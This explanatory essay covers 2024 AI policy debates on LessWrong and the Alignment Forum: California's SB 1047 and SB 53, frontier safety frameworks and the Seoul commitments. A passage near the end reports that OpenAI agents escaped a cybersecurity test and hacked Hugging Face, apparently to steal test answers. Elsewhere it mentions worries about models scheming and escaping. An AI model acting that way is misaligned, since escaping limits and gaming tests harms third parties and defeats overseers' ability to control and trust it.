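# Policy Writing on the Alignment Forum in 2024: SB 1047 and Frontier Safety Frameworks

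## How policy posts reached the Alignment Forum

The AI Alignment Forum is a website where researchers discuss alignment, the problem of getting powerful AI systems to act as people intend. The team behind LessWrong, an older and much broader discussion site, launched the Forum in 2018 and still runs it. Most posts on the Forum are technical, but in 2024 writers on the two sites also argued about policy. They debated SB 1047, a California bill that would have put legal duties on the developers of the largest AI models, and the pledges that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul that May. They also debated two companies' own safety rules: Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

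The two company documents are what people now call frontier safety frameworks. In a framework like this, a company states which severe risks it will test its most capable models for and how it will respond to the results. The same company usually runs the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the document. The underlying question in most of the 2024 debate was whether such a policy binds anyone. This was also true of the debate over the bill, since a law is the obvious alternative.

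### Two sites, one database

Most of the policy posts seem to have been on LessWrong only, so "Alignment Forum" is a loose label for this writing. The two sites share accounts, code and a database, and the Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, from 2021, explains how posts move between them. Anything on the Forum appears on LessWrong automatically, but a LessWrong post reaches the Forum only if a Forum member or an administrator promotes it. The Forum had about 50 to 100 members at the time, and doing alignment research for a living was not enough to become one. Non-members could also submit a post directly to the Forum. The post went up on LessWrong at once, and the administrators took up to three days to accept or reject it for the Forum.

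Every Alignment Forum post also appears on LessWrong, where Forum posts make up a minority of all posts. People use "crosspost" for a copy in either direction between the two sites, and also for an essay copied from a personal blog.

The two sites also count votes differently. Both show a score called karma, but the Forum shows only the karma a post has earned there, while the main LessWrong score combines both sites. For example, Paul Christiano's October 2023 post on responsible scaling policies stood at 103 on the Forum and 221 on LessWrong. A post with a low Forum score can therefore have a respectable LessWrong score, and the two scores are not comparable.

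Policy was never off-topic on the Forum. The FAQ describes a range of discussion running from technical models of agency to "the strategic landscape". In a survey during the Forum's open beta, 34 early users rated how often they wanted to see each of eight kinds of post, none of which was policy or governance. New theoretical alignment research was rated highest, at 4.4 out of 5, followed by machine-learning research at 4.2.

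### How much policy writing the Forum carried

The best evidence is the Alignment Forum's *Responsible Scaling Policies* tag page, which collects posts on that subject and held six in April 2026. Five date from 2023. The sixth, Anthropic's October 2024 announcement of its rewritten policy, had 19 Forum karma and no Forum comments. Christiano's 2023 post had 24 comments there, and a post by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had 45.

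An earlier copy of the same Alignment Forum page, from September 2024, lists only the five posts from 2023. DeepMind's framework and the Seoul pledges had been public for more than three months by then, but the page had no post about either.

Six is an undercount of the Forum's policy writing, because people apply tags by hand and miss some posts. Sam Bowman's *The Checklist* (2024) deals partly with policy but does not carry the tag, and there may well be other such posts. The essay describes what Anthropic would need to get right for advanced AI to go well. Bowman, who led a safety research group at the company, put it on a personal site on 3 September 2024. Oliver Habryka, who heads the LessWrong team, then crossposted it to the Forum with permission.

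The Forum also keeps a history page for each tag, but an entry there does not prove that a post was ever on the Forum. These pages probably draw on the shared database and list LessWrong posts along with the Forum's own. The page for the *SB 1047* tag listed twelve posts in December 2024, which may overstate how much the Forum debated the bill. One of them is an appeal to Californians to contact their representatives, and another is about finishing a documentary in six weeks. The April 2024 page for the *AI Governance* tag includes a call for fellowship applications and a post titled "God Coin: A Modest Proposal". The Forum vets its submissions heavily and is unlikely to have accepted all of these.

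The main policy posts of 2024 fall into the groups below, subject to that caution. The dates of the LessWrong posts come from the site's *AI Governance* tag page.

| Post | Author | Date in 2024 | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q&A on Proposed SB 1047 | Zvi Mowshowitz | 2 May | LessWrong |
| New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit) | Zach Stein-Perlman | 21 May | LessWrong |
| Thoughts on SB-1047 | Ryan Greenblatt | 29 May | LessWrong |
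| Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments | RobertM | 27 July | LessWrong |
| Guide to SB 1047 | Zvi Mowshowitz | 20 August | LessWrong |
| The Checklist | Sam Bowman | 3 September | Forum and LessWrong |
| What is SB 1047 *for*? | Raymond Arnold | 5 September | LessWrong |
| My takes on SB-1047 | Leo Gao | 9 September | LessWrong |
| Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy | Zac Hatfield-Dodds | October | Forum and LessWrong |

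A member could have promoted any of the LessWrong posts to the Alignment Forum. Greenblatt and Gao both do technical alignment research, so their two posts are perhaps the most likely to have been promoted, but this is unconfirmed. Anthropic staff wrote both of the posts confirmed to have been on the Forum, and the outside criticism is confirmed only on LessWrong.

### Did policy writing grow in 2024?

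Rough evidence suggests that the number of policy posts fell in 2024, despite SB 1047, the summit and a run of new company frameworks. No yearly count seems to exist for either the Alignment Forum or LessWrong, but a count through a little more than the first half of the list on LessWrong's governance page gives about 134 posts from 2023, 99 from 2024 and 135 from 2025. The list is not in date order and the rest of it could change the picture, though a big rise in 2024 should have shown up in the part counted. 2023 had been unusually busy, with an open letter calling for a pause in AI training, a US executive order and the first international AI safety summit, in Britain.

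The only published attempt to measure the share of policy writing is from April 2025, when Habryka classified a sample of LessWrong posts with the AI tag. He judged 34% clearly relevant to governance and another 12% "maybe" relevant. The person who had raised the subject by complaining that LessWrong neglected governance applied a narrower definition to the same posts and got 12–15%, or 9–13% without the complaint itself. Habryka granted that the classification was not obvious. He had counted anything relevant to AI policy, even if policy was not the direct subject, and guessed that 10–20% of all LessWrong posts would qualify by similar standards.

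This figure is a weak basis for any claim about trends, because it falls by more than half depending on the definition used and there is no 2024 figure to compare it with. The claim that policy writing surged on these sites in 2024 therefore has no good support. The subject matter did change, however. In 2023 people argued about frameworks in principle, with only one company's policy to look at, and a year later they had several texts to read closely.

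### The dispute of 2023

The 2024 writers inherited the idea of a responsible scaling policy (RSP) from ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In September 2023, it proposed that each AI developer adopt a policy specifying what level of AI ability the developer could handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions continuing to deploy models or build stronger ones would be too dangerous until the protections improved. Anthropic published the first such policy the same month. The name later caused some confusion because "RSP" is the title of Anthropic's document, and some writers also use it for any company's framework.

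Frontier safety frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. A typical example is the ability to give real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into numbered grades called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and a model that crosses a threshold needs the protections of the next grade up. Test results depend heavily on how hard the testers try. One person who had helped draft Anthropic's test procedure stressed that a model needed to succeed in only 10% of attempts to pass a task, and that testers were supposed to spend roughly $1,000 on computing for each task. With a stricter pass mark or a smaller budget, the same model could appear to fall safely below the threshold.

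A company also has to decide when to test. Frameworks usually tie this to effective compute, meaning the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computation of the last one, and its training method needs half as much computation to get the same results, its effective compute is four times as large. A framework can require new tests each time effective compute grows by a set factor. This should catch a dangerous model before it is far past the threshold, but this isn't certain, because nobody knows in advance how much more capable a given increase will make a model.

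Once a model passes a threshold, the company can no longer rely on a clean test result and needs a positive argument that the model is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The nuclear industry and others have used them for decades. For an AI model, the company can argue either that the model could not do serious harm even if it tried, given its abilities and the controls around it, or that it would not try. Hubinger, who had helped draft Anthropic's policy, acknowledged that only a model's abilities could be tested in 2023. Testing what a model would choose to do was an unsolved research problem, and in Hubinger's account these policies would lead to a good outcome only if someone solved it.

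In "RSPs are pauses done right", Hubinger addressed the campaign for a pause in AI development. He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and that writing this condition into a scaling policy turns a vague demand into a concrete one that a company or government can adopt. Several commenters were not persuaded that the demand had been vague. The open letter of March 2023 had asked specifically for a halt of at least six months on training anything more powerful than GPT-4. Others said that their condition for resuming was a scientific understanding that did not exist yet, and that nobody could turn this into a test score. The objection most relevant to later events was that a policy might look adequate to governments when it was not, which would be worse than an obviously bad policy. Hubinger shared this worry and gave it as a reason to push companies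 and governments for good policies.

Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, the parent body of ARC Evals, was also in favour but made weaker claims about what companies would do without being required to. He thought voluntary commitments were no substitute for regulation, because not every company would make them, oversight would probably be poor, and the public ought to demand more safety than developers would offer. He praised Anthropic for naming test results that would trigger stronger protections, and for promising to define the next level, ASL-4, before training models beyond ASL-3. The most relevant weakness he found was that Anthropic could change its policy by publishing the change and getting its own board to approve it. He thought this was much better than nothing, since it forced a deliberate decision, but he wanted effective independent oversight. Anthropic has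 kept revising the policy, and in March 2026 GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, described the latest revision as the most significant so far.

Christiano's post drew a long exchange on the Forum over its claim that a very good RSP, implemented effectively, could cut the risk from AI dramatically, perhaps tenfold. A commenter called this wild, arguing that even a strong international treaty would lower the chance of catastrophe only from about 60% to 50%, because so much depends on how hard alignment turns out to be, and a pause of a few years would not change that. Christiano answered that the tenfold figure assumed international coordination to regulate AI. The commenter then raised their own estimate of the reduction factor from around 1.15 to around 1.25. Christiano's concession matters more than the revised number, because it shows that the most optimistic estimate anyone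 gave for RSPs in this debate assumed government backing, and a company acting alone could not expect to achieve the same reduction.

The main case against RSPs came from simeon_c (2023), in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. There, simeon_c argued that other industries already know how to manage dangerous technology, and that RSPs leave out core components of their method while understating the risks. The framework let companies oversell and underdeliver, so simeon_c expected it to do harm by default and wanted to start again from established risk management. He or she objected particularly to the word "responsible", arguing that nobody could rule out a 1% risk of extinction from models at ASL-3 and that "catastrophic scaling" might be a more honest name. As a practical alternative, simeon_c suggested calling the documents "Voluntary Safety Commitments".

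The two camps largely agreed about the name. Christiano also thought it reasonable to object that a private company imposing a 1% risk of extinction is not being responsible, and allowed that the term might be wrong. They also differed little on whether a company's promise is enough by itself, but they disagreed about how such promises would affect the chances of legislation. Christiano expected them to help, by giving regulators working practices to copy and by making serious precautions seem normal, and said he would have significant reservations if he believed the opposite. To simeon_c, the misleading label was itself a policy problem, because officials who heard "responsible scaling" might conclude that someone was already dealing with the risk. Neither had much evidence in October 2023, when Anthropic's policy was a month old and no legislature had yet had to choose between a company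 framework and a statute.

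## California's SB 1047, from introduction to veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in California's legislature on 7 February 2024. The bill was largely about company frameworks. Each developer would write its own safety policy, and the law would attach consequences to what it had written. The bill originated partly in the circles that read LessWrong. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander recalled that a former girlfriend had explained AI risk to a state senator and had learned a few months later that he was thinking hard about how to help.

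Few people paid attention to SB 1047 until the spring, when objections spread across Twitter and Substack within about a week, as Zvi Mowshowitz described in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* Mowshowitz, who writes long commentaries on AI news, read successive drafts of the bill for LessWrong. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists many versions, dating from the spring to late August. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

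### What a developer had to do

The duties applied only to the developer of a "covered model". The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined this as a model whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at the average market price of cloud computing. A company that retrained someone else's covered model counted as a developer itself if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. If it did less retraining than that, the original developer kept some responsibility for the result.

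The bill was about "critical harm", which had four forms:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same scale of harm from a model acting with little human supervision, if a person doing the same thing would be committing a serious enough crime
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

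Information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated hackers, and be able to shut it down promptly. The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, so a developer that let people download its model did not have to be able to shut down their copies. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol that set out its tests, the conditions for a shutdown and the procedure for changing the protocol. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer then had to follow the protocol as written and publish a redacted copy. It could change the protocol, but had to publish any material change within 30 days.

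Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. Each year from 2026, an outside auditor with access to unredacted documents would check compliance. A senior executive would also sign an annual statement for the state's attorney general.

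The bill required companies to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. These included theft of a model and a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The bill also protected employees from retaliation for taking concerns to the state, even about models too small for its other provisions to cover. Companies also had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints and send each complainant a monthly update.

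The bill allowed fines only for violations that had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The fine could be up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for the cheapest covered model. The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction without showing such harm or threat.

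A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of rivals with similar models. A company that wrote a vague protocol to keep its options open would therefore have taken a legal risk that no voluntary framework carried in 2024.

### What the amendments removed

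The version that most forum writers first read differed in two ways. It had a regulator, the Frontier Model Division. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March draft, described the division as a state entity to oversee the development of these models. This version also had a "limited duty exemption", which let a developer avoid most of the obligations by determining that its model was not capable of mass harm and explaining why to the regulator.

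In *Thoughts on SB-1047* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought this exemption would be important. He expected the next models above the size threshold to be harmless in practice, so their developers could simply claim it. After spending about four hours on the bill and the post, he concluded that the bill was pretty good but his suggested changes could substantially improve it.

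By July, the bill no longer let developers well behind the leading companies claim an exemption before they started training, which would substantially raise costs for some of them. Greenblatt was now less sure about the bill, but still thought it was probably net positive.

The spring drafts also covered a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations if it could be expected to perform about as well as a 2024 model trained with more than that. Greenblatt understood this clause as a way to account for better algorithms. In June legislators replaced it with the $100 million cost test. This gave small companies a clear threshold, but it also tied the bill to the size of the training run, which became Newsom's main objection.

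The August amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and left a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, five of whom the governor would appoint. Under the final text, regulations and guidance drafted by the state's Government Operations Agency needed the board's approval, but the board could not block a model. One LessWrong commenter thought the board could now only advise, which somewhat understates its power.

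### Anthropic's letter and the argument over timing

Anthropic prompted many of the August changes, as Mowshowitz noted in *Guide to SB 1047*. In a July letter to Wiener, the company had said that it could support the bill if legislators amended it, and asked for deterrence instead of enforcement before harm. Under its proposal, companies would have wide freedom over the content of their protocols, but a poor protocol would count against them in court if a catastrophe happened. Before any harm, the state could act only in a few cases, such as when a company had no protocol or lied about it. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew what good practice was. As evidence, it said that it had spent months on its Responsible Scaling Policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch.

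This is a serious argument, because a regulator that writes the wrong tests into law could make companies spend their effort on them. RobertM replied on LessWrong, going through the proposed changes one by one and criticizing the narrower enforcement. Deterrence is limited against the risks that worried people on that site most, because a lawsuit is little use if the harm is large enough to bankrupt the company, and no use if no one survives to bring it.

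Legislators gave Anthropic part of what it wanted. They restricted fines to cases of harm or imminent threat, but kept injunctions, audits and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Mowshowitz saw many of the changes as strict improvements and a few as big compromises that weakened the bill's protection. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it was not certain of this.

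The company's position has since become stricter. Its chief executive proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them, and they include required risk assessments, testing and auditing, and outside evaluators with the same access as employees.

### What supporters expected from it

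Another August change replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care". Reasonable care was already the ordinary standard in negligence law. It requires people to take the precautions that a sensible person in the same position would take, but does not make them liable for every harm that follows. Some critics objected that, under either phrase, a developer could not know in advance what a court would find reasonable.

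Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, signed a letter supporting SB 1047, although the company's leadership opposed the bill. In *My takes on SB-1047* (2024), Gao described reading the full text before signing to form an independent opinion, then discussing the terms "reasonable care" and "materially contribute" with a law professor. One of the bill's sponsors had recommended the professor, so the check was not fully independent, but it was more than most people in the debate did.

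*What is SB 1047 for?* (Arnold, 2024) began with a question from the technology executive Emmett Shear, who thought the bill no longer looked harmful but could not see how it would make anyone safer. Raymond Arnold answered that it would mostly hold companies to safety processes they had already promised and might abandon. Arnold also saw it as a tripwire that would eventually force officials to respond, when tests showed that a model was dangerous and the company offered a poor plan for controlling it. Arnold admitted that the amended bill no longer let the state refuse permission, so its supporters would then need to win another political fight. They would also need good outside audits and tests of whether a dangerous model was nonetheless safe, and neither existed.

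A commenter under the post thought the strongest case for SB 1047 was as a transparency bill, but doubted that even this would work without government pressure, because companies could write long, pleasant protocols that committed them to very little. The commenter gave Anthropic's policy as an example, saying that apart from some specifics on security, it left company leaders to decide whether a risk was too high and the safeguards good enough.

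The final text addressed this by demanding objective, checkable requirements, but someone in government would have had to read the protocols closely and object to the weak ones. Removing the dedicated regulator made that less likely.

Others expected the bill to matter mainly after a serious but survivable disaster, when victims would have a much stronger case if the company had wrongly told the state that it could shut its model down. Someone replied that a disaster would produce new laws anyway, so SB 1047 would make the most difference if no disaster happened, by giving officials a reason to look earlier. Both effects are plausible, and the first requires the government to do less.

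### The case against

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with many AI investments, set out start-ups' case against the bill in an August letter from its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. He called the thresholds arbitrary and shifting. He argued that training costs were rising, so start-ups that seemed far too small to be covered in 2024 might soon spend $100 million on a model, and that the state could change the definition every year. The concern about costs was reasonable, but the one about shifting thresholds was weaker because the agency could change only the number of operations. The $100 million minimum was set in the bill and rose with inflation, so the agency could not extend the rules to a company that spent less on training.

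Eight members of Congress from California also wrote to Newsom and called the bill's concerns hypothetical, as Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, recounted in 2026. Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told the site they did not regret their opposition. Khanna still preferred federal regulation.

A more philosophical objection on LessWrong was that regulators look for things to regulate. One commenter imagined Newsom seeing a false image on social media and calling the attorney general to shut down the model that made it. The commenter expected officials and courts to stretch the phrase "other grave harms", which ended the bill's list of harms. Another user offered to bet that judges would apply the text as written. The bill's wording supports the second user, since it required those other harms to be as severe as mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

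The commenter had a better argument about informal pressure. A state body could publish guidance on misinformation, and companies might follow it to avoid trouble, without any court ruling on it. The bill required developers to consider state guidance but not to obey it. How much pressure this would have created depended on the officials, and it was never tested because the bill was vetoed.

### The veto and the question of size

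In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe and accepted that a California-only law might be justified, but he objected to the bill's design. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data, and for putting strict standards on basic uses of a large model. He wanted rules that were based on evidence about the technology and could keep pace with it.

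Mowshowitz thought this overstated the burden, since the bill mostly required a company to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. Newsom's point about sensitive settings also fits a different kind of law. SB 1047 aimed to prevent mass casualties, and a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if no hospital or bank uses it.

Events have partly proved Newsom right about size. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. SB 1047's initial test would not have covered any of those models. A LessWrong reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that the test might still have covered the largest models, because "most" leaves room for a few bigger ones.

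The bill allowed for this problem by requiring the Government Operations Agency to update the operations threshold by January 2027 and every year after that, taking into account which models had turned out to be dangerous. So Newsom's complaint that the bill could not adapt was wrong about the operations threshold, but right about the cost minimum, which the agency could not lower. By a rough calculation, an Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2024, running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 70 million hours for 10^26 operations, which would cost $140 million at $2 an hour. At the same prices, 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million. Even if the agency had lowered the threshold to 10^25, models of that size would still have been exempt because they fell below the cost minimum.

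Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that a 10^26 threshold alone could miss capable models, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

The clause that legislators dropped in June 2024, which covered models based on their performance, would have worked better here. Almost any leading model of 2026 outperforms what 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024, so the spring drafts would have covered it however little it cost to train. But the clause would eventually have covered small companies and university laboratories too, as start-ups had feared. The objection to regulating by size was a good reason to amend the bill but a weak reason to have no law, and the law that Newsom signed a year later also starts at 10^26 operations.

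### The laws that followed

That law was SB 53, also by Wiener, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a frontier AI framework. An analysis for the California State Assembly stressed that the bill set no particular standards for the framework's content and required developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. SB 53 defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

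| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Company must follow its own policy | Yes | Yes, for large developers |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Reporting an incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, after harm or imminent threat | $1 million per violation, with no harm needed |

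SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek a fine of up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to comply with its own published framework, even if nobody is hurt. In this one respect it is stricter than SB 1047, whose fines would have required harm or an imminent threat. But $1 million is only 1% of the smallest training budget that SB 1047 would have covered, and a company can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

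A law that holds a company to its own safety framework is also harder to enforce when the framework is unclear, because the company can dispute what it means. *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law*, a February 2026 post on the blog Intelligibberish, sets out an allegation involving such a dispute. OpenAI had rated its GPT-5.3-Codex model as high-risk for cybersecurity, then argued that its framework did not require the safeguards that critics thought went with that rating.

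The first big test of SB 53 came that summer, when OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents joined the attack, apparently to steal the answers to the test. In August, a state official told a legislative hearing that the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report. The legal research group LawAI explained that three of the law's four types of incident clearly did not apply. The fourth applies only if a model deceives its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

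Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack. The bill's definition of an incident fits better, since it included a model acting without a user's request and had no exception for tests. But the bill would have applied only if the models were above both size thresholds, and leading companies usually keep their training figures secret. The stronger argument for SB 1047 is its provision for audits. The hack's outside investigators could look at only 18 days of activity, and they agreed with OpenAI not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. An auditor under SB 1047 would have had a legal right to the necessary documents.

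In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation, and the California Department of Justice announced a subpoena (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November, Bonta sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). That charge is broader than breaking a published framework, so the case may not settle how effective SB 53's framework clause is.

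New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows much the same model. It also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has since passed a similar law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

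The European Union went further, covering smaller models and setting higher penalties. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model because of its capabilities, which is close to what Newsom had said he wanted. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It enforces the Act's own duties to assess and reduce risk, so a company's published framework matters mainly as evidence that the company is meeting those duties.

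A federal law could still override state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Mission Local reported in September 2026 that the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law. Two months later, in *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues (2026) advised California on how to implement SB 53 and suggested that federal policymakers learn from the results.

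## The Seoul commitments and Google DeepMind's framework, May 2024

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before 16 companies made a joint safety pledge at the AI summit in Seoul. The framework was only about six pages long. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) called it exploratory and hoped to have it fully in place by early 2025. They thought the models of the day could not yet pose the risks it covered.

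### How the first version worked

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* starts from Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), DeepMind's name for capability thresholds. To set them, DeepMind identified the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then the minimum abilities it would need to do so. There were seven CCLs, one for autonomy and two each for biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. A model would reach the autonomy level if it could acquire resources without human help and use them to run and sustain extra copies of itself on rented hardware. It would reach the lower research level if it could greatly speed up work at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, and the higher one if it could fully automate AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

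DeepMind aimed to test its models each time effective compute, an adjusted measure of training computation, grew sixfold, which it equated with a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. It also aimed to test them after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training a model gets after its main training run. Passing a test was an early warning that a model was approaching a CCL, so DeepMind wanted the tests to be easy enough that a model would pass well before it got there. For example, if a model would reach a CCL at 600 units of effective compute, it should already pass the test at 100. A model that failed at 90 units could then grow sixfold, to 540, and be tested again before it reached the CCL.

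After a model passed an evaluation, DeepMind would write a response plan, choosing safeguards from two scales. The security scale, from 0 to 4, covered protection against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Level 0 was ordinary industry practice, and at level 4 people would generally have no access to the weights. The deployment scale, from 0 to 3, covered measures to stop users from accessing a dangerous ability. Level 2 required a safety case and a successful test by a red team, people who try to defeat the safeguards. Level 3 required high confidence that nobody could use the ability, which DeepMind did not yet know how to achieve.

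If a model passed the warning tests before the right safeguards were ready, DeepMind would either pause its development or release, or take other steps, such as running more precise tests, to make sure that it did not reach a CCL unprotected.

### The critique and DeepMind's replies

The next day, Zach Stein-Perlman (2024) argued on LessWrong, in *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious*, that the framework contained no commitments. It often used the word "aim" but never "commit", and even the sixfold testing schedule was only an aim. Stein-Perlman found the testing plans reasonable, but thought DeepMind should not get much credit for plans it had not promised to carry out.

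DeepMind staff replied in the comments that they preferred to try the Framework for a while and fix any problems, because the science was at an early stage. They added that DeepMind was already running such tests without a formal commitment and had published results in its Gemini 1.5 report. Anthropic's early trouble with its own policy suggests that this caution was reasonable, but without a formal commitment, nobody could yet accuse DeepMind of breaking its Framework.

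Several other criticisms were about what the document covered:

- **Internal use.** It was unclear whether "deployment" included a company's own use of a model, which could be dangerous if the model was helping to build its successors. Rohin Shah, who had helped develop the Framework, answered that it meant external deployment unless otherwise stated, though some safeguards also applied internally. Stein-Perlman replied that those safeguards seemed to be about employees misusing a model, and was more worried about a model scheming and escaping.
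- **Models already released.** Stein-Perlman had found nothing about testing a model after release, when users may discover ways to get more out of it. DeepMind staff said that the three-month rule was meant to cover this too and apologised for the wording.
- **Misaligned models.** The safeguards dealt only with people misusing a model. DeepMind staff agreed, and explained that they had started with misuse because it seemed likely to appear first.
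- **Security.** Stein-Perlman had assumed that Google was already at about level 2 or 3, and was disappointed to see level 0 labelled as the status quo. The reply was that Google already took many precautions that the document did not list, including a programme against insider threats.

These replies clarified some of the wording but did not resolve two larger complaints. The framework did not tie test results to particular safeguards, although DeepMind had written that it would work on this. DeepMind also had not promised to publish its results, or even to announce that a model had crossed a threshold.

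One commenter thought it unfair of Stein-Perlman to call Anthropic's policy promising and OpenAI's unpromising, since OpenAI had at least given its best guess at rules for the most dangerous models, while Anthropic had put off writing any. Stein-Perlman answered that OpenAI's thresholds were too high and that Anthropic at least admitted the gap. The commenter had identified a real problem with grading these documents, because a company that writes a specific rule is easier to criticise than one that postpones it.

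Mowshowitz reached a similar verdict in June, in *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), though he thought any framework was far better than none. He credited DeepMind with applying its rules to all of Google, whereas OpenAI's rules did not apply to Microsoft, which received all of OpenAI's models. His main new criticism was the long gaps between tests. OpenAI had promised to test at every doubling of effective compute and Anthropic at every fourfold increase. If effective compute grew 64-fold, OpenAI would test six times, Anthropic three times and DeepMind only twice. The longer the gap, the more a company relies on abilities improving smoothly as models grow. Mowshowitz also noted that the framework left out persuasion, although DeepMind had tested Gemini 1.5 for it. On safeguards, he complained that "we have mitigation levels, but we have no mitigation plans."

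### What the companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May, 16 companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu.ai from China. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold.

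This was firmer language than DeepMind had used four days earlier, but most of the important decisions stayed with the companies. Each would set its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and could base them on a model's abilities, its safeguards, an estimate of risk or other factors. Each would also judge whether a model had crossed a threshold. A company could change its approach if it published its reasons, and could withhold commercially sensitive information. It had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders were involved in checking its work. There was no penalty for breaking the promise, and no government or other body had the job of deciding whether a company had broken it.

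The text did require thresholds clear enough to assess whether a model had breached them. Outsiders could at least check whether companies met this requirement and the deadline.

### Who kept the promise

Only four companies had published frameworks by September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), and one of them, the start-up Magic, was not among the original 16 signatories. Many more frameworks came out around the deadline of 10 February 2025. On 19 February, The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks AI companies' promises, said that most of the signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the pledge.

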